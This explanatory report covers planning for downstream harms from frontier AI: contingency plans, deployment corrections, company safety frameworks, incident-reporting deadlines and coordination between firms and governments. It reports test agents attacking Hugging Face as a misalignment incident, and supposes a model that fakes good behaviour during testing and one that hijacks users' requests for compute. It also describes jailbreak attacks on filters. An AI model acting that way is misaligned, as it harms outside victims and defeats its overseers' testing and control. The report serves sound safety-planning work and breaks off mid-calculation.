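# Planning for downstream harms from frontier AI systems before release

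## What downstream harm is and what preparing for it involves

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, together with the software that runs it. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine, whereas a narrow system only does something specific, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A few companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train frontier models and sell access to them, and many other firms build products on top. As a result, a model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. For example, a criminal might use one to write code that locks a hospital's records.

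Planning for downstream harm means deciding, before a system is released, who will act if the safeguards fail, on whose behalf and with what money. A developer can write contingency plans, set aside funds for repair, consult the people at risk and choose who gets access first, and governments can prepare too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model release in its glossary as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. A release can be a trial with a few vetted organisations, a product for all customers or a free download, and some of these are easier to reverse than others. The developer can cut off ten vetted organisations in an afternoon, and it can withdraw a model from all its customers, though this would cause them some disruption. But once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained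 model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't take those copies back.

Downstream harm is harm to people or organisations outside the developer that results from a system's use, misuse or malfunction. Whether harm is downstream depends on who bears it, regardless of where the system was running or who was at fault. Suppose an AI agent, a model set up to plan and act through software tools, deletes part of its developer's own code. The developer bears the loss, so this is not downstream harm. If the deleted files included customers' records, the customers' losses would be downstream harm.

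### Three cases

The clearest case of downstream harm is misuse by a customer. For example, someone with a paid account has a model write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to one recipient, and uses them to steal a company's files. This harm is downstream because the company is outside the developer, even though the customer probably broke the terms of service and the model may have worked as designed. The definition leaves open whether the developer owes the company anything.

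An internal test can also cause downstream harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no customer had asked them to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, classed the attack as a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents departed from what their developer intended. A plan that takes effect on the day of release would have started too late, and one built around customer support would have missed a victim that need not be a customer.

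Großmann also cautions against inferring fault from outcomes, because a system that does what its makers intend can still cause harm by accident, and one that departs from their intentions may cause none. He compares this to negligence law, in which courts judge an act by what a person could have known beforehand. The same standard suits preparation, since neither harm nor the absence of harm proves how well a developer planned.

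Slow harm is the hardest kind to fit to the definition. Consider a person who comes to depend emotionally on a chatbot and withdraws from friends over a year. If the dependence leaves the person worse off, it counts as downstream harm because it follows from use and affects someone outside the developer, even though nobody attacked anyone, the software did not malfunction, and the user may describe the product as a comfort. Such harm is difficult to plan for because it has no clear starting point, and so no obvious trigger for a plan. The loneliness that the chatbot seems to cause may also be the reason the person started using it. A single complaint is therefore weak evidence, and a developer would have to follow many users over months. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for gauging how well a country could withstand AI-related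 harm, leaves emotional dependence to future versions.

### Prevention, response and aftermath work

Prevention lowers the chance that harm occurs. Developers do this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and turning some customers away. Response takes place while harm is under way or about to spread. The developer suspends an account or withdraws the model, and someone warns the likely targets. Aftermath work is the repair, defence, support and compensation that a release makes necessary for others.

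The work of dealing with a release's aftermath may begin before anyone has suffered an attack. If a new model makes it easy to find flaws in old software, every hospital that runs the software has to update it, even if no one ever attacks that hospital. The update takes staff time and may mean a night with the systems down, and the hospital pays for it. A developer that counts only confirmed attacks will therefore understate the burden its release has placed on others.

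A measure that protects future victims may not help existing ones. Withdrawing a model after a hospital has lost its records may protect other hospitals, but it does not recover the records. The first hospital still needs people who can restore its systems, and a developer that has only practised withdrawing models is not prepared to help with that.

### The chain from development to impact

Much of the current thinking goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the route to harm into five stages and considers what society can do just before each. The table follows the paper's example of a criminal who phishes for an arms manufacturer's secrets.

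| Stage | In the phishing example | What can intervene just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a capable model | Leave out the dangerous ability, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access | Release in stages, enforce terms of service |
| Use | The criminal generates the messages | Avoid: hide staff contact details, make punishment credible |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets in | Defend: train staff, flag suspect emails, restrict access to files |
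| Impact | A foreign state buys the secrets and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues call interventions at the top two stages capability-modifying, since they change what AI can do or who has it. Interventions at the other three stages are adaptation, which reduces the damage from a capability without limiting its spread. The distinction comes from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the changes in weather that still occur.

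Where a measure belongs depends on when it takes effect, which may not be when somebody carries it out. A court punishes a criminal after the crime, but the threat of punishment deters other people who are considering one, so it helps society avoid harmful use. The false documents take effect only after the theft, but the company has to plant them beforehand. Most remedies also have to be set up before they are needed, so preparing for downstream harm consists largely of advance work. A backup generator helps a hospital during a blackout if someone has already bought it, and a city restarts its power grid faster if its engineers have rehearsed.

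Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation is needed because control over capabilities weakens with time. Training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a given capability, and some will release it without safeguards. Small teams can also cheaply remove safeguards from published weights, and weights can leak, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta first shared it with researchers on request. Restrictions also affect legitimate users. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders medical students.

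Adaptation may still not come in time. According to the same paper, society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the danger, and AI is moving faster than tobacco did. The causes of harm from AI are also harder to trace. In an accident, what to count as the initial harm is partly a matter of choice, which is the difficulty with emotional dependence. Bernardi and colleagues offer their avoid, defend and remedy measures as aids to brainstorming and make no claim about how well any of them works. They recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give other people time to prepare, though this helps only if someone uses that time.

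### When better response saves more than better blocking

A small calculation shows how the stages trade off. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that criminals with a model's help make 1,000 attempts in a year to break into clinics. The model's safeguards and the clinics' own defences together block 90 per cent. Each success costs a clinic $200,000, of which backups and emergency help recover 20 per cent. The loss that remains is

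attempts × (1 − share blocked) × loss per success × (1 − share recovered)

or 1,000 × 0.10 × $200,000 × 0.80, which comes to $16 million.

| Invented scenario | Successful attacks | Share recovered | Remaining loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | $16.0m | none |
| Blocking rises from 90% to 92% | 80 | 20% | $12.8m | $3.2m |
| Recovery rises from 20% to 50% | 100 | 50% | $10.0m | $6.0m |
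| Both improve | 80 | 50% | $8.0m | $8.0m |

Better response saves nearly twice as much as better blocking here because it raises recovery by thirty percentage points, while better blocking stops only two percentage points more. Each extra point of blocking saves $1.6 million, compared with $0.2 million for each extra point of recovery. In general, better response saves more when it reduces the unrecovered share by a larger fraction than better blocking reduces the unblocked share. Here, the unrecovered share fell by three-eighths, from 80 to 50 per cent, while the unblocked share fell by one-fifth, from 10 to 8 per cent.

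So the case for response is strongest where safeguards already block most attempts and are hard to improve without refusing honest users, and where nobody has yet put much effort into recovery. It is weaker where safeguards are poor. If they stopped only half of attempts, raising that to 80 per cent would cut the number that get through by three-fifths, and a thirty-point improvement in recovery could not reduce harm by as much.

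The formula leaves out losses that cannot be recovered, such as a death or a patient's history that strangers have already read. It also doesn't show that compensation moves a clinic's loss to whoever pays, without reducing the total, or that the four quantities change together. If a way around the safeguards spreads among criminals, the blocked share might drop from 90 to 40 per cent within days, and 600 clinics would need help instead of the 100 planners expected. A repair team sized for the average year would then recover much less than half. Planners should therefore estimate what share they could recover in a bad year.

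### Measuring how well a society could cope

The share recovered depends as much on the place as on the model. A country whose clinics keep good backups will lose less to the same attack than one whose clinics do not. Gandhi and colleagues criticize developers' risk assessments for relying heavily on tests of the model and neglecting the conditions it will be released into. Their framework, SCAF, groups measurable indicators under three headings.

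Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or, for a biological attack, a dense population in poor health. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on immediately after a shock. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how quickly organisations install software fixes and how many security professionals a country has. The number of local users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can serve as a proxy for the number of security professionals. For chemical and biological attacks, the indicators include stockpiles of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training more security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

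The headings overlap. For example, a weak hospital system is both a background condition and a lack of means to cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, as the harm that results if nobody responds, but dropped it because it would be too hard to put into practice.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They did not give an overall score, because no one had defined adequate resilience and many of their sources were rankings, which compare countries without showing whether any of them is ready. They found an index for biological risks that published its component scores, but none for cybersecurity with usable components. The exercise still identified gaps in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and security practice within government. These findings can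 help officials decide what to fund, but they don't forecast losses. Gandhi and colleagues leave the evidence for choosing one indicator over another to later work.

They also suggest that a developer could use the results before release, for instance by setting stricter refusals in countries with low cyber resilience. This may suit harms that stay in the user's country. But cyberattacks cross borders, and a customer in a well-prepared country can attack a clinic in an unprepared one, so the developer would need to consider where the likely targets are as well as where the users are.

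Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, reverse the method and ask how a company that deploys AI agents strengthens or weakens a society's resilience. Wide reach adds to vulnerability because more institutions depend on the product. Monitoring tools and help during an incident add to coping capacity. Limits on use in critical settings add to adaptive capacity, as does reporting failures openly so that others can learn from them. They tried their indicators on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what a company has promised or described but reveal little about how it would behave in an emergency. Another limitation is that the help they list under coping capacity goes to the company's users, who may not include the hospital with the locked records.

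The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to, and recover from shocks and harms. In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They gave resilience its own heading, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Part of the reason was models with downloadable weights, which were estimated to trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months. The research agenda, which does not bind developers, includes work on faster repair of software flaws, shared reporting of incidents and better ways for institutions to recover from disruption.

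Simons and colleagues note that technology companies use the word "resilience" in promotional material. They raise the objection that talk of resilience makes the technology seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people downstream, who must adjust to it. They keep the term in its social-scientific sense, but the objection still applies. Citing the 2026 international report, they add that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party has reason to spend too little on it. A developer that urges society to become resilient without saying who will do the work or pay for it is mostly describing what others should do.

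### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test of these ideas so far is the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

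Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released the model only to selected defenders, mostly large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. It also provided usage credits and donations. The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had models of similar skill.

The repairs depend on coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maintainers privately and sets a deadline, after which the details become public. The secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before there is a fix, and the deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. For many flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what it knew without giving the details away. It said it would publish the details once a fix was in place.

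Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the count of serious vulnerabilities at more than ten thousand by 22 May, and in June *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. These counts are Anthropic's own. The company reported in May that finding flaws was no longer the slow part, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Much of that is aftermath work, and maintainers already faced it while the model was still closed to the general public.

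## Contingency plans for a model already in use

A contingency plan is a written plan, made before anything has gone wrong, for what people will do if it does. Five tests help to tell a real plan from a statement of good intentions:

- Trigger: what event sets the plan off?
- Action: what will people then do?
- Decision-maker: who can order the action, including at night or when the usual person is away?
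- Resources: which staff, tools and money are ready?
- Rehearsal: have the people involved practised it?

Suppose a developer commits in writing that if its monitoring finds ten accounts getting instructions for a nerve agent within 24 hours, the security team's duty manager will restrict the model to approved customers. Two engineers are always on call to make the change, and they practise it every three months. This plan passes all five tests. A promise to respond promptly to serious incidents passes none, because nobody could tell when it applied or whether the developer had kept it. A plan that passes can still be bad, for instance if the developer should act long before ten accounts have the instructions.

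### Restricting a model after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a framework for restricting or withdrawing a model that proves dangerous after release. Companies had already done both by then, but the paper found very little public work on how to do so. Its method comes from cybersecurity, where companies have planned for break-ins for decades. A deployment correction is any change a developer makes to a model in use to stop or limit harm. The paper sorts these corrections into five groups, drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues (2023) on testing models for extreme risks.

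| Correction | What the developer does | A situation it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain accounts, or keeps only approved ones | One customer is writing malicious code |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Automated accounts are producing propaganda in bulk |
| Limits on capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, stops customers retraining it | The model is giving out designs for pathogens |
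| Limits on use cases | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from the web and other tools | The model is making errors in software that runs a power grid |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts power to its servers, or destroys it | Harm is spreading and nobody knows the cause |

These measures are necessary however well a model is tested before release. Testers work in a closed setting, and some harms appear only when a model is connected to other software and available to people who want to misuse it. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. And a model can become more capable after release, when its developer updates it or users find better ways to run it.

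O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this last problem with an invented company that lets customers send more prompts per hour. The change unexpectedly makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It keeps the limit for several months while it identifies those responsible. A developer that has drawn up a list of approved customers in advance can cut off everyone else without cutting off an ambulance service.

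Developers may try to remove a dangerous ability by training the model further on human feedback, but this mostly steers the model away from certain answers and may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Filtering the model's outputs is also an incomplete fix, because a filter stops only what it detects.

### Preparing the response

O'Brien and colleagues divide contingency planning into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation starts with a specific threat, such as a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The developer then chooses what evidence would show the threat was becoming real, such as a user designing a dangerous new pathogen with the model's help, and decides how it would respond. In their example, staff hold an emergency meeting, then restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else back to an older model until the company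 fixes the problem.

The written plan should list the scenarios and their triggers, the members of the response team, and the decisions each member may make. The team needs lawyers, communications staff and outside specialists as well as engineers. Staff should train with the plan and update it when people leave or the technology changes. Since no list of scenarios will be complete, the plan should also include general rules for unfamiliar problems, including how to judge severity and what temporary limits to impose during an investigation.

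Deciding who may shut down a model is difficult because the plan should make a shutdown likely when one is needed and unlikely otherwise. Some harms happen too fast for people to meet and decide. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic limits suit such cases, but they work only for problems that someone foresaw, so people also need the power to step in. A company can give many employees that power. Toyota let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon's customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Giving more people this authority makes a missed emergency less likely but leads to more false alarms.

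In another of their invented cases, a model with internet access begins to hijack other users' requests a week after release, to get more computing power for a task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of its replies have nothing to do with what users asked, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30 per cent. Once users have marked 3 per cent of replies as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit shuts out everyone but a few essential customers, who still get strange replies. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and orders an emergency shutdown without further permission.

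The plan in this story has a trigger, an action and a decision-maker who is awake, but the trigger is slow. Only about one in ten faulty replies goes directly to a person who could mark it, while the rest go to other software. If 15 per cent of replies are faulty and every affected person complains, complaints will still cover only about 1.5 per cent of all replies. They can't reach 3 per cent until the faulty share doubles. Where a model's users are mostly other programs, a developer needs a trigger that does not depend on complaints.

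### Monitoring, execution and recovery

After release, a developer can repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, scan what users send and receive, and collect reports from researchers, customers and the press. Staff must then separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events, such as authorised security tests, which is difficult because there are so many alerts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model handles 10 million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, so staff receive about 10,000 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 834 hours, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. Automatically blocking the flagged users would save that time but cut off some 10,000 innocent people a day.

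For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a graded response, in which weak evidence is enough for a mild measure, such as filtering one answer, but only strong evidence justifies a shutdown. They also warn that people who see mostly false alarms begin to treat every alarm as false. The test of resources therefore depends partly on whether there are enough people to read the alerts.

Once staff confirm a serious incident, they tell the authorities and other companies with similar models, judge how severe it is, and start to contain it. Containment stops the harm from spreading, and remediation fixes its cause. If a user has designed a pathogen with the model's help, closing the account may contain the problem. If the user has already sent the design to others, the company can't contain that leak, but it can still restrict access to the model so that nobody else does the same. The company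 can then retrain or otherwise change the model to stop it from giving such answers, and test whether the change has created new faults.

Recovery includes deciding whether to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, and they want outsiders involved in the tests. The developer should also find out why its earlier checks missed the problem and share what it learns with others in the industry. Customers may receive refunds or service credits, but the people a malicious user has attacked may not be customers. The framework has much less to offer them in the aftermath, so it is mostly a plan for response, in the terms of the previous section.

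### Downloaded weights and dependent customers

Nearly all of these corrections depend on users reaching the model through the developer's own service. When people run a downloaded copy on their own computers, the developer cannot suspend their accounts, count their prompts or filter the model's outputs. It can forbid certain uses in a licence, but it will struggle to detect breaches. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their framework and advise developers to keep control of access. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen, and it may arise if a business partner holds its own copy, unless the partner's contract requires it to carry out the developer's corrections.

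A cloud provider can sometimes stop a harmful operation when the developer can't, because most large-scale use of AI runs on rented computers. The provider could cut off the operation once someone had traced it there, but tracing takes time and may require intrusive access to records. A provider also can't stop someone who runs a small copy of the model on private hardware.

Downloadable models can also weaken the controls on closed ones. In a third hypothetical scenario, people use a leaked model to develop attacks on the filters of a more capable commercial model, which then gives out dangerous instructions. The commercial model's developer considers limiting access to approved customers, but users of the leaked model might break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

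Withdrawing a model can also harm people, which has been a practical concern since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026. A product that a business has built on the model may stop working, and if that product supports medical care or essential services, the interruption could cost lives. Milder corrections can also disrupt customers' work. If the developer halves the length of text a model accepts, a law firm that feeds it long contracts will get errors instead of summaries. Even switching to an older model may not help a customer whose software relies on something only the newer one can do.

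A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, so few customers could have come to depend on either. A company may hesitate to remove a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year, even when a fast decision matters most. If it does remove the model, it also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

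O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers before release. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a person who can do the job by hand. Contracts should allow emergency restrictions, and uptime guarantees should make an exception for them. Otherwise customers could bring claims against a developer for restricting a model for safety reasons. These steps reduce the disruption from a withdrawal, though a customer may sign the contract and never build the backup. A developer could check by switching the model off for an hour at an agreed time, which would also serve as a rehearsal.

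### What three companies have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and the safeguards those capabilities require. METR (2025) compared policies of this kind and found that their shared elements included a commitment to stop deployment plans if dangerous capabilities appeared before the right safeguards were in place. The companies describe what they will do with a model they have already released in less detail than their plans for withholding one.

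OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about two pages but does not reproduce it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, is about assessing risk and deciding what to develop and deploy, and has no section on incidents. Anthropic addresses incidents in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 ahead of California's law.

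Of the three, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its response most closely to a measurable trigger. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards, and sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches one. Because these thresholds are based on capability, a model far below them could still contribute to a harmful incident, for example by giving false information to a hospital. OpenAI responds to a wider range of signals, since it may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then use the response plan to judge whether the event counts as an incident and how severe it is, but the public description doesn't include their criteria.

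An October 2024 outline on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) links a specific trigger to specific actions. The trigger is the discovery of a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If monitoring or an outside researcher found one, Anthropic planned to patch it. If an immediate patch was impossible, staff would change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. This is close to a usable plan, although Anthropic called the outline non-binding and it covers only one kind of problem.

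The actions that other developers describe are more general. OpenAI undertakes to investigate an incident, contain it, find its root cause and work on longer-term solutions, which would be sensible after almost any incident in any industry. It does not set out when it would block an account and when it would withdraw a model. Google DeepMind's staff draw up what it calls a "response plan" after a model has crossed an alert threshold, so it is not a contingency plan. The response plan may be to add safeguards, or to set a new alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. Google DeepMind explains, reasonably, that it can't always foresee which safeguards future models will need.

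OpenAI's plans have had a similar gap. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, sixteen months after that version appeared, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

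Anthropic is the most explicit about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and settle any resulting deployment plans. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. This process suits reports that appear every three to six months, but it does not settle who can restrict a model at short notice, including overnight. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and objects that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

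OpenAI gives more detail about its staffing in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a campaigning non-profit. The company describes response leads, thresholds for escalating problems and on-call rotas in several departments. Its governance framework also includes round-the-clock response to security incidents. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure the policy gets enough resources. Neither company gives staff numbers or a budget, so outsiders can't tell how many people are on a rota.

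The evidence that developers rehearse their contingency plans is weaker than the evidence for other parts of their planning. OpenAI may hold a retrospective after an incident, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it had built past lessons into its plans. Learning from a real emergency is valuable, but it requires a harmful emergency to happen first. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public reward programme. Finding jailbreaks tests whether safeguards hold, but it doesn't give staff practice in responding when they fail.

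Companies have good reason to keep parts of a plan secret, since an attacker who knew that ten suspicious accounts would set off an alarm might use nine. That reason doesn't apply to the job title of the person who can withdraw a model or the date of the last drill. On the published evidence, OpenAI comes closest to a full contingency plan for incidents, but outsiders can't verify most of it.

### Deadlines for telling governments

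The law has begun to fill some of these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer's published framework must outline its system for responding to incidents, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has its own timetable for serious incidents.

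| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice: a death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

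A company that operates in all three places should plan for the shortest deadline that might apply, because staff may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they are facing. It also needs a quick way for engineers to notify lawyers. But the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may learn of it late and still report on time.

Under California's *SB 53*, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, which helps if a victim notices one before the developer does. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. Outsiders could use it to see how often incidents happen, but probably not to judge how well a given company handled one.

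A large developer that breaks its own published framework may have to pay a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The penalty gives developers some reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to promise less, because a promise to take appropriate action is much harder to break than a commitment to withdraw a model within two hours.

California may not receive every report. The California Legislature allows a developer to follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's reporting requirement, even if that rule doesn't involve reporting to California. The developer only has to declare that it intends to follow the federal rule. The state would then depend on the federal government to pass on any reports it received.

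### Two incidents in 2026

The two incidents below can show how long it takes for someone to notice a problem and for the news to reach the people who need it. Neither was an ordinary product release, so we can't learn from them how well a company would withdraw a model that customers depend on.

OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage.

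OpenAI identified the likely source of the attack a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had told the public about it. A developer can't carry out its contingency plan until it knows that its own system is involved. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack or raised an alert that nobody followed up. The first problem would require better detection, and the second would require more staff or clearer authority.

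The legal deadlines would have made little difference to Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended, and the EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. The attack also may not have met the legal definitions. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm, and a serious attack on one company could fall well short of both. Because these reports go to public authorities, a developer's own plan should also name someone to call the victim.

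The other incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government received a report of it in September, at least two months later. As with Hugging Face, we can't tell the cause of the delay from its length. Poor monitoring may have kept those responsible from discovering the access until September, or they may have known since June and told nobody. A useful incident report would give the date of discovery as well as the dates of the event and the notification. Whatever its cause, the delay matters for a health service because officials can't check patients' records or warn anyone until they know what has happened.

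OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. *Axios* reported the same day that OpenAI had ordered a two-week pause in the training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI later wrote that it had also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

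Pausing training disrupts customers much less than withdrawing a product, because nobody has yet built anything on the unfinished model. But OpenAI chose its pauses after the attack. To turn them into a contingency plan, it would have to write down what would make it pause again, who could order the pause and what it would need to see before restarting. The pauses also did not repair the damage at Hugging Face, where claims for payment followed.

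## Response plans shared between companies and governments

Even a developer with a good contingency plan controls only part of the response to a serious incident. It can close accounts and change its model, but it can't install a software fix in a hospital, and it may not know which hospitals run the affected software. The software's maker, the cloud provider, the hospitals and the health authorities each control another part. If all of these organizations have written their plans separately, the developer may expect the health authorities to warn the hospitals while the health authorities expect the software's maker to do it.

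*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that these organisations tell one another, before a crisis, what would make them act and what they would then do.

### The case for sharing plans

Mengesha argues that prevention will sometimes fail, because even safeguards that work 99 per cent of the time will let some harm through. This is hard to dispute after the attack on Hugging Face. Mengesha thinks extra effort would now do more good in preparing the response, but does not want developers to spend less on prevention and still considers it more useful against threats to human survival. The case for preparation is plausible where safeguards are already strong, but Mengesha does not estimate how much good extra effort would do in either area.

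One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in a biological laboratory. Security engineers could trace the attack, but health officials would have to judge whether a pathogen had escaped. No single body has authority over AI developers, cloud providers, laboratories and hospitals, so they have to cooperate on a response.

Companies and governments each pay for their own readiness, while much of the benefit goes to others. A developer that keeps engineers on standby reduces losses at hospitals that may never have been its customers. It also risks losing customers if it restricts its model. Mengesha adds that vagueness helps a company because it leaves managers free to bargain with regulators and competitors.

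Mengesha concludes that companies will invest less in readiness than would be best for society. They still have some reason to invest, because a company that handles an incident badly can lose customers and face lawsuits. Developers' existing incident plans are consistent with this. The size of the shortfall depends partly on how much of the harm the developer bears, which governments can change by law.

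### The threshold experiments

Mengesha supports the argument with an experiment about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate €20 fund.

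The students first made non-binding announcements of how many chips they meant to buy, then bought chips. With a known threshold of 150 chips, a group could succeed if everyone bought 15. Each student would then finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range after the students had decided.

| Threshold | Groups of ten that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
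|---|---|---|
| 150 chips, known | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sudden drop between the second and third rows follows from the value of one more chip. When the range is 10 chips wide and the group's total falls inside it, an extra chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by a tenth. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, so even an expensive chip is worth buying. When the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.80 to the buyer and costs €1. It is still worth €8 to the group as a whole, but a selfish player will not buy it. The switch comes at a width of

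loss ÷ (cost of a chip − payment per chip) = €15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

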